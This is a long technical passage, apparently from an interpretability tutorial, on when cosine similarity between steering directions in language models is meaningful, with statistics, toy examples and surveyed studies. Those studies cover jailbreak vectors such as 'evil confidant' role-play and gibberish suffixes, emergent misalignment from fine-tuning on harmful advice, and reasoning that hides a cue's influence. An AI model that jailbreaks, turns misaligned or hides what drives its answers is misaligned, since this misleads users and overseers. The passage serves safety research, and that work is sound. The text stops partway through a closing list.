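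Suppose two difference-of-means directions contain nothing but sampling noise. Let v₁, v₂, … be the variances of the activations along their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Apart from a factor that cancels, the dot product of the two noise vectors has a standard deviation of √(Σ v_k²), and the product of their lengths is about Σ v_k. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about

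√(Σ v_k²) / Σ v_k = 1/√d_eff, where d_eff = (Σ v_k)² / Σ v_k²

The effective number of dimensions, d_eff, equals d only if all the variances are equal. If ten of 4,096 directions share half the variance equally, d_eff is about 40 and the standard deviation is 0.16, ten times the simple baseline. A cosine of 0.3 would then be 1.9 standard deviations above zero instead of 19.

Shuffling labels gives this null distribution without a formula. For each behaviour, you pool the prompts with their controls, randomly reassign the labels in the original proportions, and recompute the direction. You then take the cosine between the two shuffled directions, and repeat the whole procedure about 1,000 times. If the prompts come in matched pairs, you swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs instead. If 3 of 999 shuffled cosines are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) =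 0.004. Collecting more prompts does not narrow this null distribution, because averaging shortens the noise vectors without changing how their directions are distributed.

A cosine that passes this test is unlikely to come from sampling noise alone, but the two directions may still share something unrelated to the behaviours. For example, if responses that show a behaviour are usually longer than the controls, every direction contains a component for length. Directions from unrelated behaviours provide a stricter null distribution, because they share such components too. Twenty unrelated behaviours give 190 pairs, and the cosine of interest can be ranked among the cosines of those pairs. Because each behaviour appears in 19 pairs, the 190 cosines provide much less information than 190 independent ones would.

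The comparison behaviours should resemble the two behaviours being studied in everything except the proposed relation. If the two behaviours are kinds of harmful advice, for example, directions for two kinds of harmless advice are a better comparison than directions for formality or language.

### The ceiling set by noise

Noise also limits how high the cosine can get. Each estimated direction is the true direction plus an error that depends on which prompts were used. In many dimensions, the errors e_a and e_b are nearly perpendicular to the true directions and to each other. They therefore make the estimates longer but hardly change their dot product:

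observed cosine ≈ a·b / √((‖a‖² + ‖e_a‖²)(‖b‖² + ‖e_b‖²)) = true cosine × √(r_a r_b)

Here r_a = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖e_a‖²), which is also the expected cosine between two independent estimates of a. If r is 0.5 for both directions, the estimates for two behaviours with the same true direction have an expected cosine of only 0.5. Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_a r_b) corrects for this. Psychologists have used the same correction for correlations between unreliable tests since Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904.

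The split in step 5 gives the cosine h between two half-sized samples. The full sample has half as much squared error as each half, so its r is 2h/(1 + h). For example, h = 0.6 gives r = 0.75.

For matched pairs of prompts, r can also be predicted from the individual differences. If the differences for two randomly chosen pairs have an average cosine of r₁, the direction from n pairs has

r = n r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) r₁)

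| Average cosine between two differences | r with 10 pairs | r with 50 pairs | r with 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report a similar dependence on sample size for Llama 2 7B. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour of AI assistants. Directions computed from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while those computed from 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99 with each other. In Braun's thesis, directions from 100 samples had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from 500 samples for most datasets, and 150 samples were enough for 0.95.

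These figures probably make the directions look more stable than they are. In the thesis, the smaller sets came from the same 500 samples as the reference, so they shared some of its noise. If a dataset just reaches 0.9 at 100 samples, two independent sets of 100 would have a cosine of only about 0.76. Overlap may also explain some of the 0.99, since each dataset has only 1,000 samples.

The correction is unreliable when r is low. With r = 0.1 for both directions, an observed cosine of 0.08 becomes 0.8 after correction, even though 0.08 may be well within the null distribution. It is better to compare the uncorrected cosine with the null distribution first, and to correct it only if it is unlikely under that distribution. The correction also assumes that the errors of the two directions are independent, which is false if both directions use the same controls.

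### When both directions subtract the same controls

Let g₁ and g₂ be the average activations for two behaviours and k the average for a control group that both directions subtract. The squared distance between g₁ and g₂ is ‖(g₁ − k) − (g₂ − k)‖². Expanding it and rearranging gives

(g₁ − k)·(g₂ − k) = (‖g₁ − k‖² + ‖g₂ − k‖² − ‖g₁ − g₂‖²) / 2

If the three averages are all a distance L apart, the right-hand side is L²/2. Both directions have length L, so their cosine is exactly 0.5. The averages form an equilateral triangle, with 60-degree angles. Two behaviours can therefore have a cosine of 0.5 even if they have nothing in common except that both differ from the controls.

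An unusual control group makes this worse. Suppose each group has a component of its own, of length p and q for the two behaviours and s for the controls, all at right angles to each other. Then

cos = s² / √((p² + s²)(q² + s²))

With p = q = 1, the cosine is 0.2 when s = 0.5 and 0.8 when s = 2. Shuffling the labels can reveal the artefact if the shuffled comparison keeps the original design. For example, shuffling the labels among three groups of equal size and subtracting the same shuffled control group from the other two gives cosines that average about 0.5 instead of 0.

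Separate controls solve this only if they are of different kinds. Two random halves of the same set of trivia questions have independent sampling noise, but computing each direction still subtracts whatever trivia questions have in common. Controls matched to each behaviour avoid this. For example, requests for harmless instructions could be the controls for requests for dangerous ones, and questions about who made a model could be the controls for questions about its secret instructions.

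Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Their harmful prompts asked how to do things such as synthesise cocaine or forge money, and their self-reference prompts asked the model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The controls for both were ordinary questions such as "What is the speed of light?" They used ten prompts of each kind to find the directions. For each kind of refusal, they trained a linear classifier to separate its prompts from the ordinary questions, and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. At layer 20, the two directions had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

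To try to rule out an artefact from the shared questions, Khindkar and Povarova trained a third classifier to separate harmful from self-reference prompts directly, and it was perfectly accurate in cross-validation. Along its direction, the harmful prompts averaged 81.2, the self-reference prompts −78.4 and the ordinary questions 2.9. This shows that the two categories differ, but it does not rule out the artefact. If all three groups were equally far apart, the ordinary questions would still fall midway between the other two along this direction.

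The artefact usually raises the cosine, so it does little to weaken the paper's conclusion that the two directions are distinct, but it also means that the positive cosine is not evidence of a shared refusal component. Other numbers in the paper allow a rough check. The harmful and self-reference averages lie 145.8 and 132.6 from the ordinary average, and at least about 159.6 from each other, if the third classifier's direction has length one and the averages cover the same prompts. The law of cosines then puts the cosine between the two difference-of-means directions at 0.35 at most, below the 0.5 expected for three equally distant groups with nothing in common.

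The ordinary questions were also a poor match for the harmful prompts, most of which asked for instructions instead of facts. At layer 9, the features that best distinguished harmful prompts were mainly about procedures, such as step-by-step guides. The highest cosine to expect between two behaviours may also be well below 1. For the harmful category, the classifier's direction and the difference-of-means direction had a cosine of only 0.68, although both came from the same 20 prompts. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the difference-of-means direction contains several components, but noise from such a small sample could also lower the cosine.

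In a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the cosines ranged from 0.28 at layer 12 to 0.39 at layer 20. This is weak evidence that the geometry is a stable property of the two kinds of refusal, because the prompts and shared controls did not change. Khindkar and Povarova use interventions as well as the angle to argue that the directions have different roles.

### Different directions for the same behaviour

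Even with plenty of data, one behaviour can produce several directions. Braun and colleagues used seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. With 250 samples for each direction, the cosines between directions from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 for the same behaviour and samples. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lowest values. The directions still steered the model about equally well on average, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type tended to be easy with the others.

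A low cosine is poor evidence that two behaviours are unrelated, especially if the prompts had different formats, because the directions may share a small part that affects the answer and differ in larger parts that reflect the format. Computing each behaviour's direction separately in two or more formats and comparing the results gives a more realistic ceiling for the cosine than splitting one dataset in half. If directions for the same behaviour score only 0.4 across formats, a score of 0.35 between two behaviours is high.

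Agreement among the individual differences also matters, because an average direction can be stable even if it describes few of the inputs well. In the first row of the table above, pairs of differences have an average cosine of only 0.03, but averaging 250 differences gives a direction with r = 0.89. A typical individual difference would have a cosine of about √0.03, or 0.17, with that direction.

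To relate this agreement to steering, Braun and colleagues measured how much steering changed each sample's score difference, which is the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the answer that doesn't. Steering increased this difference on average but decreased it for about a third of samples, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, the individual activation differences had clearly higher cosines with their average than in the six hardest. Across all 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer samples whose score difference decreased.

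Separation along the direction was also a significant predictor. Braun measured it as the distance between the average projections of activations with and without the behaviour, divided by their typical standard deviation. In the datasets that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the direction. Both measures come from the training data, so a researcher can compute them before steering anything. However, all these results come from multiple-choice questions and one older model.

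If two behaviours both have low agreement, you can infer little about individual inputs from a high cosine between their averages. Suppose each behaviour consists of two unrelated types of case, and the behaviours have only one type in common. If the types are equally common and equally strong, the averages have a cosine of 0.5, although half the cases in each behaviour have no counterpart in the other. Clustering the individual differences before averaging can reveal this partial overlap.

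### Whether the ordinary dot product is the right one

Using cosine similarity to compare concepts assumes that the ordinary dot product measures the angles between them correctly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training gives no reason to expect this. A language model scores each word y by taking the dot product of the text's final activation vector λ with the word's vector γ(y). Multiplying every γ by any invertible matrix A and every λ by the transposed inverse of A leaves all the scores unchanged, but it can change the angle between two word differences, such as "queen" minus "king" and "roi" minus "king". The recommender systems studied by Steck and colleagues have the same problem.

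*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to choose A so that texts and words lie in a shared space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the idea that concepts are directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park and colleagues choose among the possible dot products by requiring that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. English versus French and male versus female can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian can't, because one combination would require a word to be both French and Russian. They call a dot product that meets this requirement a causal inner product.

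They estimate it by assuming that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any concept that can vary freely of the first. Knowing that the word is French, for example, reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leaves a whole family of possible products, from which they choose a simple one without claiming a principle for the choice:

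⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product of the vectors after whitening them with C, the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. Suppose the word vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8, but their causal inner product is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0.

This formula is for differences between word vectors. Difference-of-means directions come from activations, which change in the opposite way under A, so at the last layer the corresponding product is aᵀ C b. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding a to the activation changes the score of word y by a·γ(y), and aᵀ C b is the covariance between the score changes from a and those from b. The cosine based on this product is therefore their correlation over the vocabulary. Two directions are similar by this measure if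 they raise and lower the scores of the same words.

Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, capitalisation, gender and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were between related concepts, such as the ten about verbs and the four about languages. They also used C⁻¹ to convert the gender direction for words into a direction for activations. When they added this direction to the final activation for "Long live the", the most probable next word changed from "king" to "queen". In the same kind of test, the relative probability of "king" and "King" hardly changed, as expected if gender and capitalisation are independent.

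The near-perpendicular pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques both this work and a follow-up on Gemma 2B, applied the follow-up's method to other groups of words. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Groups of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave the same pattern, as did replacing the trained vectors with random ones. According to the critique, this happens because whitening pushes all the word vectors towards right angles, and most directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

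The blocks of related concepts are more informative because random directions would not produce them, but shared baselines probably explain part of them. The directions for French to German and French to Spanish are both calculated by subtracting French words, so if the three languages are equally far apart, the cosine between these directions is 0.5 by arithmetic alone. The steering results are better evidence for the product because they depend on how the directions change the model's output.

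Unrelated concepts can also be nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) measured ordinary cosines for the same 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 and found that word differences were clearly aligned within a concept and almost perpendicular between concepts. They suggest that training causes this. For the model to give some words a probability near zero, the dot product between a concept's direction for texts and its direction for words must be large, which makes both directions long. The dot products between different concepts must stay small, so their cosines are close to zero.

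The proofs cover a simplified model in which every word fully determines its concepts, which is not true of real language. In the simulations, concepts that depended on each other also tended to become nearly perpendicular given enough dimensions. So under either product, a cosine near zero does not show that two concepts are independent.

Park and colleagues do not address the middle layers, where researchers usually compute directions for behaviours. The argument against the ordinary cosine is weaker there because coordinates in the residual stream can't be stretched freely, but that doesn't prove the cosine is meaningful. A practical check is to compute the cosine before and after whitening, with the same nulls and ceilings. If two behaviours stand out from unrelated pairs in only one of these versions, the result depends on whether one whitens, and the data do not settle that choice.

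### Why no fixed cut-off works

The congruence coefficient used in factor analysis has the same formula as cosine similarity. Factor analysis explains people's results on many tests by a few underlying factors, and researchers use the coefficient to compare a factor found in one group of people with a factor found in another. By convention, a value of 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity, and 0.95 or higher means the factors can be considered equal.

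Those cut-offs suit lists of numbers that are often all positive and rest on large samples. For example, a factor's loadings (how strongly each test depends on it) might be spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9. Two unrelated factors would then have an expected cosine of about 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.03), or 0.92. Unrelated directions in a language model usually score much lower, but identical ones may also score far below 0.95. Khindkar and Povarova report that some interpretability work uses a cosine of 0.1 as the limit for "near-orthogonal", and the same objection applies to that limit.

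The table shows how the same cosine of 0.45 can have two very different meanings:

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cosine | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average for unrelated behaviours | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation for unrelated behaviours | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| r for both directions | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Cosine after correction for noise | 0.90 | 0.47 |

In the first comparison, the cosine is 4.3 standard deviations above the average for unrelated behaviours and close to the maximum possible given the noise, so the true directions may be almost the same. In the second, the cosine is only half a standard deviation above that average, and better data would barely change it, so those two behaviours are about as similar as a typical unrelated pair.

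## Testing whether similar directions mean a shared mechanism

To test whether one mechanism produces two behaviours, a researcher has to steer with the direction of one behaviour, or ablate that direction, and measure the other behaviour. Researchers often take a high cosine between the two directions as evidence of a shared mechanism, but the cosine alone can't establish it.

If steering with a direction for flattery makes a model agree with false claims, that direction is enough to cause the agreement, though the model may normally come to agree in some other way. If ablating the direction stops the model from agreeing with false claims, the agreement depends on it. Both results together are much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than either alone.

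### Jailbreak vectors

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, an early study of jailbreaks, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared both the geometry and the effects of directions. They tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the difference between the mean activations at the last token of the instruction for the same requests with and without the jailbreak. At a middle layer, all of these vectors had positive cosines with each other, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

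They then scaled all the vectors to the same length, took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, and subtracted each vector in turn from the activations at every token. The table shows, for some of the vectors, the percentage of these jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over all types.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about writing style | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
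| "Evil confidant" role-play | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 10.7 |
| Gibberish suffix (GCG) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random vector | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

The gibberish suffixes are meaningless to a human reader and differ from prompt to prompt, but their vector also blocked role-play and the other readable jailbreaks. Disturbing the model with the random vector was enough to stop about a third of jailbreaks or more, sometimes only because the answer broke off. The jailbreak vectors stopped far more and usually produced a clear refusal.

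The cosines add little to this evidence, because every jailbreak vector is calculated by subtracting the same average activation for plain harmful requests. That shared baseline alone can give a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the reported range. The baseline may also explain part of the transfer, because subtracting a jailbreak vector adds that average back, and the models refuse plain harmful requests. Subtracting the vectors of the jailbreak types that did not work would be a useful control. If this also restored refusals, the effect would come from moving the activations back towards plain requests, not from anything specific to successful jailbreaks.

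Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model, which could be the mechanism they share. They built a direction for harmfulness from harmful requests and harmless rewrites, and measured its cosine similarity with the activations on jailbroken prompts. In most models, effective jailbreaks lowered this similarity. But the size of the drop had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak worked, so making requests look less harmful is probably not the whole explanation.

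### Emergent misalignment and the training data

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues argued that models with emergent misalignment converge on a common direction. They found that the cosines between their models' directions were mostly above 0.8, and that ablating one model's direction also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides further evidence from three published models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. An index of how closely the three fine-tunings' activation shifts agreed in direction averaged 0.90 over 24 layers, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matching form. All three models started from the same checkpoint, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, so their agreement does not show that models with other starting points would also converge.

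The paper also tested whether misalignment depends on structure that exists before fine-tuning. It had the original model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave four main directions for each of four subjects, including code, and these overlapped heavily between subjects. The paper then used the shared directions in several interventions:

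| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | – |
| Ablating the directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Steering the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% | None |

Ablating the directions only after fine-tuning removed 36 per cent of the misalignment. The finished model must therefore have other ways to express it, unless ablation at that stage is a weaker intervention. Ablating the directions during fine-tuning was not very selective, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training data. It may therefore have removed the model's ability to play a reckless character at all.

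Li and colleagues found that the convergence depends on the training data. They computed misalignment directions for models fine-tuned from Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5 32B on advice, odd tastes, insecure code, and versions of the same content rewritten as code.

| Starting model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
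| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, odd tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, odd tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In the Qwen rows, format affects similarity more than subject does. The directions for medical advice and odd tastes are closer than those for medical advice and the same advice written as code, even though the first two have little in common except that both are ordinary conversation. Noise may explain part of this, because the code versions caused less misalignment and so probably left fewer misaligned answers for estimating a direction.

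The ablation results are less likely to be noise. The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent.

It may seem strange that a direction almost perpendicular to the medical one has such a large effect. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the activation vector x raises misalignment fastest, and let r have length one. Ablating r then changes the misalignment score by roughly

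−(x·r)(r·g)

The medical direction does not appear in this formula. The factor x·r includes any component along r that all the model's activations share, so it can be large even if r is unrelated to medical advice. Misalignment rises whenever x·r and r·g have opposite signs. The increase therefore shows that the insecure-code direction affects misalignment in the medical model, but not in the way a shared misalignment direction would.

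This result comes from one ablation in one model with a low starting rate of misalignment, and there is no matching test with the financial direction. If ablating the financial direction reduced misalignment about as much as ablating the medical one, the cosine of 0.77 would have predicted the effect correctly.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim. Models that start from the same checkpoint and learn from harmful advice in a conversational format develop similar directions, and interventions transferred between the models Soligo and colleagues studied. The evidence does not support a single misalignment direction that is the same for all training data. In the system-prompt experiment, however, code shared most of its structure with the other subjects in the original model. Models may therefore have a common representation of reckless speakers that fine-tuning on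 insecure code uses less, or uses differently. The two studies can't settle this because they used different models and methods.

Even within one model, the misalignment direction only partly predicts behaviour. When Li and colleagues paraphrased questions, the component of the activations along this direction correlated only weakly with the harmfulness of the answers, at 0.15 to 0.24 across the three models tested. When they added random tokens instead, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.69.

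### Similar directions that do nothing

Two directions can also be similar because both represent the same property of a text, even if neither causes the behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the cue in their written reasoning. The researchers computed directions for mentioning the cue and steered with them to try to make the models disclose its influence.

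In Qwen3.5 9B, directions computed from different question sets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, far above the level for random directions. But steering with them had almost no effect on two of the three question sets and at most a small effect on the third. Most of these directions came from different layers, which makes their cosine similarities harder to interpret.

A comparison of two Gemma models avoids that problem. For each of four kinds of cue, Nguyen and colleagues built a direction from template answers that either mentioned or ignored the cue. At a common middle layer, the four directions had an average cosine of 0.88 in both Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. On the questions used for all four cues, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by about 7 percentage points in the 12B model but did not raise it in the 4B model. The comparison is imperfect because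 the steering took place at other layers, but the cosines don't show which model steering works in.

The cosines may still accurately reflect what the directions represent. All four directions come from similar templates, and they may encode the fact that a text discusses a hint. A claim about mechanism also requires evidence that intervening on each direction changes the behaviour associated with it. Testing each direction first takes much less work than testing every pair, and if a direction fails, its cosines with other directions are weak evidence about causes.

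The same study found that the effect of steering depended mostly on the questions and cue used for testing, and hardly on those used to compute the direction, which is a problem for transfer tests. When the researchers applied a direction from one cue to another, its effect correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the tested cue's own direction, but at only 0.11 with the borrowed direction's effect on its original cue. When they applied directions from one question set to another, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. The 0.87 and 0.97 are inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, these correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, partly because smaller samples are noisier.

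Some behaviours are therefore easy to change by steering with many directions. If steering with direction A changes behaviour B, this is weak evidence that the two are specifically related, unless directions for unrelated behaviours change B less.

### Effects that differ in the two directions

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such effects in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They studied 67 behaviours, such as giving concise answers, admitting uncertainty and refusing requests. In each model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours had a direction that reliably changed them. They steered with each direction at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

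Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested combinations had a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these effects, and the best variant explained 23 per cent. Whitening helped in the Gemma models but not in Qwen, so a researcher couldn't know in advance which version to use. Cosine similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. A value near zero therefore doesn't mean that steering will leave refusals intact, although people use this cosine to check whether steering is safe.

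Steering effects can be asymmetric, which cosine similarity can't predict because cos(a, b) = cos(b, a). In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

A small example shows how asymmetry arises. Let a and b be the directions of behaviours A and B, and let g_A and g_B be the directions in which small changes to the activations raise each behaviour fastest. For a small steering strength α,

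effect of steering A on B ≈ α a·g_B

effect of steering B on A ≈ α b·g_A

Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) are the steering directions for behaviours A and B, and g_A = (1, −1) and g_B = (1, 0) describe how later layers respond for each behaviour. Steering with a at strength α raises both A and B by α. Steering with b at the same strength raises B by 0.6α but changes A by 0.6α − 0.8α = −0.2α. The cosine between a and b is 0.6 in both cases because it does not depend on g_A or g_B.

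However, asymmetry explains only part of the failure. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric measure must get one of them wrong. Such pairs make up 18 to 26 per cent of the total, so the measure must get the sign wrong for at least 9 to 13 per cent of effects, but it could in principle be right on all the others. The larger problem is probably that the direction b, which identifies a behaviour, often differs from g_B, the direction that causes it.

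Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict side effects in another way. From ordinary, unsteered answers they learned a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer, and a linear probe r_B that predicts the score of behaviour B at the later layer. Their prediction for the effect of A on B is

(W a) · r_B

This can be asymmetric because the formula uses a behaviour's steering direction when the behaviour is the cause and its probe when the behaviour is the effect. The table compares several methods by the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects of a new steering direction.

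| Prediction from | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine with each behaviour's direction | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| W and the probes | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Average side effects of the other directions | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Side effects of the nearest direction by cosine | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Agreement between two halves of the prompts | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

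The new method beats raw cosine but remains well below the agreement between repeated measurements. Replacing Wa with the real change in activations under steering gave correlations of 0.327, 0.447 and 0.343, so knowing that change exactly would help only a little. Most of the remaining error comes from the probes, which learn to recognise a behaviour in ordinary text.

A transfer of effects doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. A single pattern, which mostly separated long, helpful answers with explanations from terse ones, explained about 64 per cent of the variation in the side effects. Two behaviours may therefore affect each other because both depend on how much the model elaborates, even if their causes are otherwise separate. About half of the significant effects stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern, which makes them better candidates for a specific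 connection.

### Different directions with the same effect

Low cosines can mislead too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that perpendicular refusal directions can still interfere with each other, because the model keeps processing the activations after an intervention. Suppose a and b are perpendicular and have length one, and a later block reads the component along a and writes a multiple of it along b:

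y = x + k (x·a) b

If x·a = 2, x·b = 1 and k = 0.5, the output's component along b is x·b + k(x·a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Ablating a before this block halves that component to 1, even though the cosine between a and b is 0.

Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Using it, they found several independent directions that could each control whether a model refuses. One behaviour can therefore have more than one mechanism, which a single difference-of-means direction would not reveal.

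Many perpendicular directions can also work through the same mechanism. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alexander Turner reported more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a small language model write code. This is possible even if later layers respond to only one direction, w. The squared cosines between w and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors could each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035, with w. If each were about 28 times as long as w, adding any one of them would have the same effect as adding w, provided the model ignored the components perpendicular to w. The cosines between the 800 vectors are all 0 whether the vectors use this one mechanism or hundreds of different ones.

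In the chain-of-thought study, Nguyen and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions and also used gradient descent to find vectors that made the model more likely to write about the cue. The two kinds of vector had similar effects, although the cosines between them were between −0.04 and 0.04 in all three models. However, these cosines come from a setting where steering had little effect in any model, so the similar effects are weak evidence.

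The same study reports a larger effect in Gemma 3 12B. A direction computed from one set of reasoning puzzles had a cosine of only 0.04 with the direction for general-knowledge questions, yet steering with it made the model mention the cue more often on those questions. But the puzzle direction came from layer 3 and the general-knowledge direction from layer 10. The layers in between can greatly alter a change made at layer 3, so comparing the two vectors directly underestimates how similar their effects are. A fairer comparison would be to steer with the puzzle direction at layer 3, record the average change in activations at layer 10, and take the cosine between that change and the general-knowledge direction.

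### Cosine as a first screen

The best reason to use cosine similarity is that it helps researchers decide which interventions to try first. For 67 behaviours there are 2,211 pairs of directions, and once the directions are available, a computer can calculate all their cosines in well under a second. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model to measure the interventions' effects. Because the calculation is so fast, even a weak screen is worth using, if the researcher doesn't treat a low cosine as evidence that two behaviours are unrelated.

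*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the screen contains some information. Raj tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each of seven depths, Raj steered with each behaviour's direction and measured the change in the probability of answers showing each of the other behaviours, which gave 1,176 effects in total. The added vector was always 20 per cent as long as a typical activation vector at that layer.

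The rank correlation between the cosines and these effects was positive in all four models, ranging from 0.214 to 0.372 with an average of 0.290. To test whether this could be due to chance, Raj reassigned the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways. The reported p-value, 0.000198, equals 1/5,040, so no other assignment gave a correlation as strong as the real one.

When the signs were ignored, the correlation was only 0.042. Cosine similarity therefore helped somewhat to predict whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower another, but it barely helped to predict the size of the effect. That size depended strongly on depth, averaging about 3.6 percentage points at 42 per cent of the model's depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths.

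If cosines and effects followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, a rank correlation of 0.29 would mean that a pair's cosine and effect had the same sign about 60 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested only the tenth of pairs with the highest cosines would find about 22 per cent of the strongest tenth of positive effects and miss the rest. Testing the same number of pairs chosen at random would find about 10 per cent.

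A high cosine between two directions seems to be better evidence that steering with them will have similar effects than that steering one behaviour will cause the other. In the table of predictions above, the most accurate forecasts came from copying the measured side effects of the nearest direction, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.52. This is to be expected, because steering with directions a and a′ changes behaviour B by amounts proportional to a·g_B and a′·g_B. If the vectors g for different behaviours pointed in random directions, the correlation between the effects of a and a′ across behaviours would be exactly cos(a, a′). Real behaviours don't depend on random directions, so the match is only approximate.

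Predicting a direction's side effects by copying those of the nearest direction requires someone to have already measured the nearest direction's side effects. Predicting the average side effects of all other directions gave correlations of only 0.15 to 0.26, so copying captures more than which behaviours are easy to change.

After the screen, and after comparing the cosine with its null distribution and noise ceiling, a test of a proposed shared mechanism could take these steps:

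1. Steer with each direction at the chosen layer and check that it changes its own behaviour.
2. Steer with a and measure B, then steer with b and measure A.
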